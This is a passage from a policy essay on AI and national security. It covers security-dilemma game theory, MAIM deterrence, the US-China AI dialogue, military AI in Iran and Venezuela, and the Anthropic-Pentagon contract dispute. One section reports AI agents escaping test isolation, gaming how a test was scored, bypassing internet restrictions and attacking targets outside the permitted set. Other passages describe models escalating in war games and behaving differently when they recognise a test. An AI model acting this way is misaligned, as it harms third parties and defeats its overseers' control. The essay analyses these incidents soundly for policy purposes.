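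Some researchers would narrow the definition of human security to violent threats against individuals, which would give a government a clear subject and make the results easier to measure. Defenders of the broad view reply that hunger, disease and natural disasters kill far more people than war, genocide and terrorism combined. At the border, the narrow definition would include a beating by an officer but not a death from thirst on a route that migrants took to avoid the cameras.

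Gary King and Christopher Murray proposed instead to measure how many years of life people can expect to spend above a minimum level in every important area of well-being, such as health, income and political freedom. Paris objected that their measure left out violence, which most people would expect any measure of security to include, and that other scholars could defend a different list of areas just as well.

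In 2004 Taylor Owen suggested choosing threats by their severity, whatever their cause, building on the commission's phrase about critical and pervasive threats to the vital core of life. By this standard a death in the desert, a return to torture or the loss of a family's only income would count as a threat to human security, but an extra hour in a queue would not. This is the best of the narrower definitions for judging an AI system because it helps the agency set priorities. The agency should first find out whether the system could cause any of the severe harms, and can leave lesser problems such as longer queues to ordinary management.

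Sending one dissident back to be tortured is as severe as a harm can be, but it isn't widespread, so an agency that required harms to be both severe and "pervasive" could ignore her. The commission insisted on keeping the individual at the centre of attention, so the better reading is that a grave enough harm to one person can qualify. People would still have to decide how grave a harm must be, and how to choose when there are severe harms on both sides. Paris's objection is therefore stronger against using human security to rank policies than against using it to find out whom a policy might seriously hurt.

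### Can anyone but a state protect people?

Another objection is that an individual has little security unless a state provides it. States have the police, courts and soldiers, and people whose state collapses often lose every part of human security at once. On this view, a government makes its people safer by protecting itself first. The commission accepted much of this, holding that human security requires strong and stable institutions and that people and states cannot be secure without each other.

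But the objection confuses who provides security with who is supposed to benefit from it. A parent provides most of a small child's safety, and we can still judge the parent by how the child fares. States also do some of the harm. UNDP cited a 1993 Amnesty International survey that found political repression, systematic torture, ill-treatment or disappearances in 110 countries. UNDP also pointed out that Iraq and Somalia had the highest ratios of military spending to health and education spending in 1980, at 8 to 1 and 5 to 1, and that both ran into serious trouble during that decade. Two countries don't prove that military spending causes such trouble, but they show that a heavily armed state can leave its people insecure.

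Other bodies can provide some protection too. The commission cited the campaign to ban landmines and the fight against HIV/AIDS, in which voluntary and international organisations took part. At the border, a charity can run water stations and a lawyer can challenge a deportation. Neither can switch off a faulty system or order the agency to release its error rates, so someone the model wrongly flags needs a court or another public body that can do both.

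## The case for restraint shared between rival states

Supporters of shared restraint worry most about AI systems that rival states build out of fear of each other. They argue that two states that arm against each other with AI may both end up less secure than if both had held back, so any remedy has to cover both. Courts can't provide such a remedy, because a court can order its own government to switch off a faulty system but has no power over a rival government.

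### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz described the underlying problem in 1950 and called it the security dilemma. No higher authority protects states from one another, so each arms itself in case another attacks, even if none of them wants a war. Its neighbours can't be sure that the weapons are only for defence, so they arm too, and the first state then has more to fear than before.

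Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that the security dilemma is worse when attacking is easier than defending, and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A line of fortresses alarms neighbouring states very little because it can't advance into their territory, but a fast tank army that gains most by striking first alarms them a great deal, whatever its owner intends.

Models that find software flaws do badly on the second of these tests and perhaps on the first. Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers may give the US government such a model up to 30 days before other defenders get it. American officials can sincerely say they want to patch American networks, but a Chinese official knows that the NSA also spies on foreign communications and has to plan for the fact that the same model could help it do so. If he speeds up China's programme, officials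 in Washington will take this as proof that they were right to hurry.

In 1982 an international commission led by Olof Palme, a former Swedish prime minister, proposed a way out of the nuclear version of this problem, which it called common security. Its members came from both Cold War alliances and from neutral and developing countries. The commission argued that neither side could survive a nuclear war, so neither could make itself secure at the other's expense. Common security doesn't require rivals to like each other. One of the commission's proposals was to remove battlefield nuclear weapons from a strip on each side of the border between the alliances in central Europe. The enemy could have overrun weapons so close to the front, so commanders might have felt they had to fire them first. Without those weapons, both sides would have been safer and could still have deterred an attack.

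### When restraint pays

Whether two states will hold back depends on what each expects to gain by racing. The numbers in the table below are invented, and higher is better. The first number in each pair is for state A and the second is for state B.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to race or hold back. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. A should therefore race whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they both race and get 4 when they could both have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the states face the same choice every year, each may hold back for fear that the other will retaliate next time. But the threat of retaliation doesn't work if a single year's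 lead is permanent, which is roughly what Amodei fears.

The table leaves out accidents. Suppose each state that races creates a danger to both, such as an AI system that escapes human control, and that this costs each of them d points on average. A state that races alone then gets 8 − d, its restrained rival gets −d, and two racing states get 4 − 2d each. The result depends on the size of d:

- If d is below 2, each state still does better by racing, whatever the other does.
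- If d is between 2 and 4, each does better by restraining if the other restrains, and by racing if the other races.
- If d is above 4, each does better by restraining even if the other races.

In the middle range, mutual restraint and a race are both stable. A state should show restraint only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above (4 − d)/2. This threshold is 50 per cent when d is 3 and 75 per cent when d is 2.5. Inspections can therefore make restraint possible between states with no goodwill toward each other, by giving each a reason to raise its estimate of the chance that the other will show restraint.

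The two governments may also disagree about the shared danger, d. If one government thinks it is 1, it will race, and the other, which thinks it is 3, should then race as well. Agreement among scientists about the risks could prevent this even if the weapons stayed the same. The argument for restraint applies only to systems that could do great harm to both sides, since the shared danger from a model that drafts memos, for example, is close to zero.

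### Speaking for humanity

Some scholars think states would find restraint easier if they focused on protecting humanity rather than the state. Buzan and Wæver use the term "macrosecuritization" for securitization on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or humankind. A scientist attempts this by warning that AI could kill everyone and that governments must therefore accept exceptional controls.

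In *Existential Security* (2020), the international relations scholar Nathan Sears proposed making the survival of humankind the core of security policy. He thought that human security and national security were both seriously limited as ways to deal with threats to everyone, and that thinking in terms of national security could make such threats worse.

Nathan A. Sears's doctoral dissertation asked why states so often fail to act on threats to humanity. According to its abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, nobody has the authority to speak and act for humanity, so the outcome depends on whether the great powers agree. Three conditions influence them: the stability of the distribution of power, the strength of the domestic groups that define the threat, and the beliefs of leaders. When these conditions favour defining security in national terms, leaders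 fear the rival state more than the shared danger.

Sears studied attempts to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits his explanation well. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic energy under an international authority, but wanted to keep its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each plan would have made the country that proposed it safer during the transition, and neither government accepted the other's. The biological case produced a treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme. The United States had given up its own biological weapons and was unknowingly restraining itself alone.

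Other researchers are similarly pessimistic. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has yet succeeded. They also complain that scholars have generally neglected failed securitizations and offered only disparate, ad hoc explanations for them. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) treats the atomic bomb as a cautionary example of states adopting a technology that could destroy them and then being unable to get rid of it. If AI follows the same course, states will find it easier to agree on restraint before their armies depend on a system than afterwards.

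But states can limit a threat without macrosecuritizing it. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms control treaties while each still put its own security first. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, recommends a similar approach to nuclear weapons, with better relations between the great powers and a move towards common security. He points out that failing to protect humanity would also defeat the main aim of national security, which is survival. A government can accept that argument without giving up its national point of view.

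Claims to speak for humanity also warrant caution. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with one of the first systematic attempts to connect security with existential risk, but ask whether the idea safeguards humanity or globalises power. McSweeney's worry about who may speak for a society applies more strongly here, because humanity has no parliament that could dispute such a claim. A powerful state could say that only its own laboratories can be trusted with dangerous models, and present its monopoly as a service to humanity.

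### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for restraint on national security grounds. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the defence contractor Scale AI at the time. They assume that states will put their own survival first, and argue that this is why a state should not try to dominate the others with AI.

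If one state hurries to build superintelligence and loses control of the system, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to find its rivals' nuclear submarines, shoot down their missiles and dictate terms. Its rivals lose in both cases, so they have a strong reason to stop the project while they can. They might covertly corrupt a training run or, as a last resort, bomb the datacentre. A government that expects this won't hurry to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it already exists.

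Such drastic thinking has precedents. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Neither attack took place, so these cases are better evidence that people are tempted to sabotage a rising rival than that states will do so.

In the payoff table, sabotage makes racing alone less attractive. With d at 1, a state that races alone gets 7, one point more than it would get from mutual restraint. If sabotage would reduce its payoff by 3 points, the threat deters it when the chance of being caught and sabotaged is above one in three. Detection therefore matters as much as the means of attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues want greater transparency into datacentres. They also want governments to tell each other clearly how they would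 escalate, and to put AI infrastructure far from cities.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes restraint only on bids for dominance. It recommends that states adopt AI weapons, make their own chips, integrate AI carefully into military command, and cooperate to keep dangerous models and chips from terrorists and small pariah states. This makes the plan more acceptable to a defence ministry, but a rival that sees a state building chip factories and drones will have to decide whether this is ordinary competition or the start of a bid for dominance. A nuclear launch is much easier to recognise because it has no commercial purpose, whereas the same datacentre can train an office assistant or a superintelligence.

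*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is somewhat sympathetic to the deterrence plan. It argues that deterrence, unlike a race, slows both sides down, and that it deserves particular consideration if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close. But deterrence also risks military escalation, and would probably delay AI rather than halt it permanently. The worst problem arises if engineers learn to protect AI projects against cyberattack and other sabotage. States could then stop a rival's project only with missiles, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

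States have good reason to secure their model weights, as Rosen and Covino recommend for defence, because doing so makes them harder to steal. But it would also make a project harder to sabotage, so a rival might conclude that it had to strike soon or lose the chance. MAIM can therefore produce its own security dilemma, and it is less stable than the comparison with nuclear weapons suggests.

### Whether talk of security starts the race

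Leicht warns that the plan's underlying assumption, that security agencies will soon have a leading part in developing AI, could be self-fulfilling. If officials and companies prepare for this, the competition may move from commerce to the military, where he expects more frantic racing and more cut corners. He also thinks the change would be irreversible, because agencies don't readily give up secrets or budgets. Unequal access to AI might give states a reason to fight before a rival's advantage became decisive. Leicht notes that Schmidt himself warned of this kind of instability in a book with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie.

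In March 2025, Leicht could point to evidence that governments were not yet treating AI like a weapon. The Pentagon's AI contracts were small. Trump had presented Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI, almost entirely in civilian terms. The Chinese government seemed to treat its AI companies more like carmakers than arms manufacturers. The evidence about the United States is now out of date, because the government has since put commercial models on classified networks and used export controls to suspend Fable 5.

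The change fits both sides of the argument, since Hendrycks and colleagues can say they predicted it and Leicht can say they helped cause it. It is unclear what persuaded the officials. Hegseth's memorandum, which uses the language of a race, looks more like the effect of a story people had been repeating than the restrictions on Fable 5 do. Those restrictions followed a report that somebody had bypassed the model's safeguards, which might have worried officials regardless of what anyone had written about geopolitics.

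The best reply to Leicht starts from the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments already see AI as a means to military dominance and that excluding them can't change this. Governments will keep watching datacentres with spies and satellites even if writers avoid describing AI in terms of security. Two governments that are privately considering sabotage are safer if they have discussed what would provoke it. Leicht partly concedes the premise, since he accepts that an external shock could easily bring the security agencies in.

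This reply is convincing about the most dangerous projects, but it doesn't justify describing AI in general as a matter of national survival. A government can warn a rival against seeking a strategic monopoly and still leave medical models and office software to ordinary civilian politics. Writers who want restraint should also specify which projects they mean, because a general warning about "the AI race" gives every agency a reason to join it.

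### Calls to slow down, and Trump's answer

In 2026 some of the calls for restraint came from people who build the systems. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* addressed the issue in July. On 12 September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed that development should be paced and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

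A company can admit evaluators without losing much, even if its competitors refuse, but a company that slows down alone is in the position of the restrained state in the table. Amodei's call for global cooperation is also in tension with his plan for democracies to gain military superiority. He could reconcile the two by saying that a lead gives democracies time to slow down, but a Chinese official has no obvious reason to welcome a pause that leaves China permanently behind.

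Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay called *Superintelligence is Arriving* on 22 November. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are, and that he said AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, cited the essay in calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A national ban would be unilateral, and would make the United States safer only if d were very large or China did the same.

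Trump has refused to slow down, although he signed a voluntary accord on internal controls with six technology companies in September. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, his term for AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said people had to be careful with it. He does not oppose every rule. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said he and Xi both wanted regulations.

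Trump gave his clearest reason for racing on returning to Washington: "Whoever wins SI wins." Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports this remark and also says he was open to working with China on safeguards. If he means the remark literally, the prize for racing alone is far more than 8. With a prize of 20, d would have to be above 14 for mutual restraint to be stable. Anyone who wants to change his mind must persuade him that the danger is much greater than he thinks, or that nobody can win as completely as he expects.

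### What Washington and Beijing agreed

During Trump's visit to China in May, the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first exchange in September. On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), while the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026).

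An incident channel addresses one cause of the security dilemma, the difficulty of telling what a rival intends. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If they had broken into a Chinese hospital's network instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether it was an accident or an attack. A prompt call from Washington, if they believed it, might have helped them guess correctly.

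In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo explains that for the channel to work, each government must first require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree how serious an incident has to be before one notifies the other. They will probably also need technical staff, and the channel may not last unless they can protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, because China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

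Trump and Xi also reached an understanding in Shenzhen that people must be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it in a television interview, but neither government put it in a written statement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved. This doesn't specify which operations are major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in five seconds counts as involved. The understanding is easy to accept partly because it limits so little. It could still be valuable for nuclear weapons, because neither side wants the other to let a machine decide whether to use them.

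Bessent added that the understanding wouldn't affect the competition, and that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. On 16 November, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department had tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through datacentres in other countries. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, analysts said that Beijing was ready to answer further restrictions in kind. Trump acknowledged that China would develop its own chips if it couldn't buy American ones. The controls, which Washington considers defensive, may therefore give China a stronger reason to build the chip industry that Washington fears.

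The next exchange in the dialogue was due by the end of November, and UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. Bessent said it would cover testing methods and the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange had apparently not happened by the 24th, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. It is uncertain whether it took place on the 27th.

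In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. This would go further than an incident channel, which is useful only once something has gone wrong, and would be easier than agreeing to slow down. Each government has its own reasons to want dangerous models tested, and could show the other how its companies test them without handing over the models.

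## Does faster deployment make a state more secure?

A government that tests models before release, whether alone or alongside a rival, accepts some delay. Officials who want faster deployment think this delay makes the country less safe. They believe that rivals are close behind, that an army that adopts a model early keeps its advantage, and that the model helps the army more than its faults hurt it. There is good evidence that rivals are close behind, but much less for the other two beliefs.

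### How far behind the rivals are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this measure, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months after American models, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that in cybersecurity the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The four-month figure in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as models four months older. The seven-month figure comes from long simulated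 attacks, which AISI gives less weight because it has only a few of them. AISI also thinks its methods slightly underestimate open models.

| Models compared | Estimated gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, overall, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, overall, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2 and closed models, cyber, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
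| GLM-5.3 and closed models, cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

American officials have produced similar figures. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 about equal overall to an American model six months older, and on cyber tasks to one four months older. It placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. However, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows a fairly steady gap.

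In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a joint report that one can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. The committees relied on an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had published such a comparison, and *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on one test GLM-5.3 had 50 successes in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview had 56. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and the test covers flaws in a single browser component, so Epoch's broader estimate is a better guide to cyber ability in general. However, an attacker may need only the ability in which the Chinese model has caught up.

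A week after the committees reported, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's answers) might widen the gap to nine months. Most published estimates are between four and nine months, with no clear trend.

A lead of a few months can also conceal a large difference in ability if the leader has just made a jump, as American developers did in April. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on the 32-step cyber range that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. A small percentage gap can mislead too. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity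 in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7 per cent gap from Stanford University's AI Index. But if the leader scores 95 on a test and the follower scores 93, the remaining questions may be the ones that matter.

### What a lead protects against

Hegseth and Stanley are right that the United States is ahead and that its lead is short. But a lead doesn't protect a country from models that are already good enough to do harm. The House committees report that an attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October. These institutions would have been no safer if American models had been a year further ahead, unless somebody had used those models to repair the institutions' software.

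Releasing models quickly may also shorten the lead. The committees say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If so, every public release gives rivals more to copy. A model that runs only on a classified network is much harder to copy this way, so rapid commercial release carries more of this risk than rapid military deployment.

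The army's lead depends on how long each side takes to put a model into service:

**lead in the field = lead in models + rival's time to field − own time to field**

Suppose American developers are seven months ahead of Chinese developers. If the Pentagon takes nine months to put a new model into service and the Chinese army takes six, the Pentagon's lead in deployed models is four months. If the Chinese army takes 15 months, that lead is 13 months, and the Pentagon could spend another six months on tests and still be seven months ahead. If the Chinese army takes two months, the two militaries are level.

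These figures are invented because neither government publishes real ones. The Pentagon's record with GenAI.mil suggests that its delays can be as long as the whole lead in models. Grok, for example, went live more than seven months after Hegseth announced it. He has good reason to look for wasted time, but a military can save time by hiring testers and preparing its networks in advance as well as by skipping tests.

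Epoch's figures also cast some doubt on the idea that a lost lead is hard to win back. Chinese developers have sometimes been 14 months behind and sometimes only four, so falling behind has not prevented them from narrowing the gap. But they have never overtaken the Americans, and the figures can't show how the United States would fare if it lost its lead. The figures also don't measure soldiers' experience of using the models, which is what Hegseth most wants to accumulate.

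### Is there a race to win?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can make governments more fearful and less willing to cooperate, even if nobody is racing yet. If a race does begin, the competitors have a reason to neglect safety, and the tension between them may lead to conflict. Even a safe victory could leave one group with too much power.

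In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh shares Leicht's worry that such talk could start a race. He also claims that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first.

The House committees, which are critical of Beijing, provide some support for that claim. They describe a Chinese policy of spreading cheap open models abroad so that foreign companies come to depend on them, which is a competition for customers. This may well threaten American security, as the committees argue, but the US government can respond by supporting cheaper American models and checking which models power stations use, without rushing AI into its own weapons.

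However, China is also modernising its army with AI, and a government that mainly wants customers today could change its aim. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that there is a finishing line than to ignore Chinese military AI.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept the racers' main assumption but argue that it counts against racing. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, they point out that racing invites attack by rivals and that developers might lose control of the system they build. They add that if the developers kept control, their government might become too strong for its citizens to restrain. They conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint if they could trust each other to keep to it, as in the earlier payoff example when the shared danger was in the middle range.

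Most military AI is nothing like superintelligence, as advocates of faster deployment can reply. A tool that plans convoys, for example, doesn't give China a reason to start a war. But the stakes of losing are also lower with such tools, so an official can't use the prospect of permanent defeat to justify rushing to deploy a tool that only saves fuel.

### Venezuela, Iran and the school at Minab

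The best evidence of military value would come from real operations, and the United States used AI in at least one war in 2026. The system reporters mention most often is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, the programme that Google left. It combines satellite images, intercepted signals and other reports to help officers find and track targets.

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the forces had used Claude in the operation through Palantir. Anthropic would not confirm this, and the report didn't establish what the model had done. It might have summarised documents or helped to plan the raid. The raid succeeded, but many raids have succeeded without a language model, and nobody has shown that this one would have gone worse without Claude.

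Officials have confirmed more about the use of AI against Iran, which the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, said they were using AI tools to sort through large amounts of data quickly and that people made the final decisions on what to strike. The Washington Post reported that Maven, working with Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

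This is fairly good evidence that the software makes the work faster, but not that officers chose better targets. Striking 1,000 targets in a day achieves more than striking 300 only if the extra 700 were worth hitting. Speed can also reduce the time for checks. If 100 analysts each work ten hours, they can spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets. If software raises the number of targets to 4,000 and nobody hires more analysts, they can spend only 15 minutes on each.

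On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Iranian authorities said that more than 150 people had died, most of them children. In early March the Pentagon said it was investigating. The New York Times then reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had relied on outdated intelligence about the building, which had once belonged to a neighbouring naval base. The Pentagon had not published the preliminary finding.

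None of those reports established what part AI played, if any. An old database entry could have led to the same strike without AI, and software that compared the entry with recent satellite images might have prevented it. Or Maven may have passed on the old entry with a high rank, and a hurried analyst may have assumed from the rank that somebody had checked it. The reports therefore don't justify citing Minab as proof that AI kills children or dismissing it as mere human error. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing the record of who or what proposed the target, what the software displayed and how long each person looked at it.

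### Judgement in simulated crises

Nobody can test a model's advice in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use war games. Later studies have followed the approach of two from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing among 27 actions that ranged from talks to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. The models agreed with the experts on many choices but could be more aggressive. Developers have since replaced all the models in both studies with much more capable ones.

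More capable models still have the problem. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models lead opposing states through a nuclear crisis lasting many turns. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), their play resembled several classic theories of strategy, but the long-standing norm against using nuclear weapons didn't restrain them. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side give way. The models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure, but they never made concessions or withdrew. A model that never suggests a concession could be a dangerous adviser in a crisis that both leaders want to end.

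A model's escalation is hard to interpret without a human comparison, because people escalate too. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) gave the same crises to several models and to human participants. Both groups chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Models from the French company Mistral escalated the most and Alibaba's Qwen the least, with people in between. This suggests that whether a military's model would be more hawkish than its officers depends on the model it chooses.

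Inconsistency may be a worse fault than aggression. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues in which models changed their decisions when the researchers reworded a crisis or ran it again. Such inconsistency makes rare recommendations hard to catch. If a model advises an attack in one run out of 20, a tester who runs the scenario ten times will miss the fault about 60 per cent of the time.

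Refusals are no more dependable. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an 11-level game in which two imaginary countries, only one of which has nuclear weapons, compete for a resource called "oranium". Several models refused when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The experiment then changed only the language of the prompt before a single decision in round ten, so any difference in the choice must come from the language. An army that relies on a model to refuse a dangerous request should therefore test many versions of the request, in every language its officers use.

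Games have limits as evidence. A model that recognises a game, where nobody dies, may take risks that it would advise against in a real crisis. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests that a model's answers in a safety test may also differ from its answers elsewhere. Most of the games also put the model in charge of a country, whereas the Pentagon says it wants tools that help people decide.

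The experiments are a good reason not to let a model make such decisions alone. They are weaker evidence about whether an officer judges better with a model than without one. The officer might ignore the model's bad advice, or trust it because the model's other recent advice was right.

### When agents exceed their instructions

Deployment also creates new dangers, and in 2026 some of them appeared inside the companies that know the models best. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. It reported in August that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents that joined the break-in seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored.

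At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In September it disclosed another hacking incident. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. It also reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then paused most work in which its most capable models use tools.

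The incidents don't show how often tests go wrong, because the companies haven't published how many ended without trouble. AISI measured a rate in a simulation. The Next Web reported in September that the institute had given GPT-6 Astra tasks with a defined set of permitted targets while OpenAI's cyber classifiers were switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside the set by tampering with software those targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

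If ten runs were independent and under the same conditions, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 97 per cent with Astra and 48 per cent with Sol. The rates in ordinary use are probably much lower, since the public version has its classifiers on and few tasks create the same incentive to attack. But the comparison weakens the case for Hegseth's rule that new models should reach users within 30 days, because the newer model was more dangerous in this test. A state that replaced Sol with Astra because Astra was newer would have a more capable model but somewhat less control over it.

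Supporters of faster deployment could answer that the companies found these faults by using the models, and that China's agents may be just as unreliable. The point about China has some merit, since a rival that deploys an unreliable agent may mostly damage its own networks. But a rival might also mistake an unauthorised attack by a military agent for the start of a war, and the army that deployed the agent might not have time to explain.

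### What would settle the argument

Governments could test much of what officials now assert about the advantages of faster deployment. Some of the tests require secret information, but all of them can be done with existing scientific methods.

| Claim | Measurement | Result that would favour speed |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals are close behind | Intelligence estimates of how long the rival's army takes to put a new model into service | The lead in the field is shorter than the delay that testing causes |
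| Early users keep their advantage | Give two similar units a tool a year apart, then move both to the newest model | The later unit still does worse after several months |
| AI improves targeting | Analysts work through past cases with known answers, with and without the software | They work faster and choose no more wrong targets per hundred |
| AI improves judgement in a crisis | Assign staff teams at random to exercises with and without a model | Teams with the model find more ways to end the crisis without giving up their aims |
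| The new weaknesses are tolerable | Count unauthorised actions on a copy of a military network while a hostile team tries to cause them | The expected harm is smaller than the harm from delay |

The estimate of the rival's speed will remain the most uncertain, because the rival will try to hide it. A government can make the other estimates itself, and some would be quick. For example, to be 95 per cent confident that an agent takes an unauthorised action in fewer than one task in 1,000, testers need to run about 3,000 representative tasks in a row without seeing such an action. At 100 tasks a day, that would take a month.

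## May a developer limit how a government uses its system?

Even when tests establish how often a model goes wrong, a military and a developer may disagree about how it should be used. Anthropic and the Pentagon took such a disagreement to court in 2026. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Pentagon officials wanted to use Claude for anything the law allows, and when Anthropic refused, they declared the company a risk to national security.

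### From a contract to a ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) contains the fullest account of the events. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's policy for that work allowed some uses that its public policy didn't, such as offensive cyber operations, but it always excluded the two disputed uses. Officials didn't treat the exclusions as a threat at the time. They gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 they awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

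That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary, exchanged drafts by email from December. In January, Hegseth required such a clause in all the department's AI contracts.

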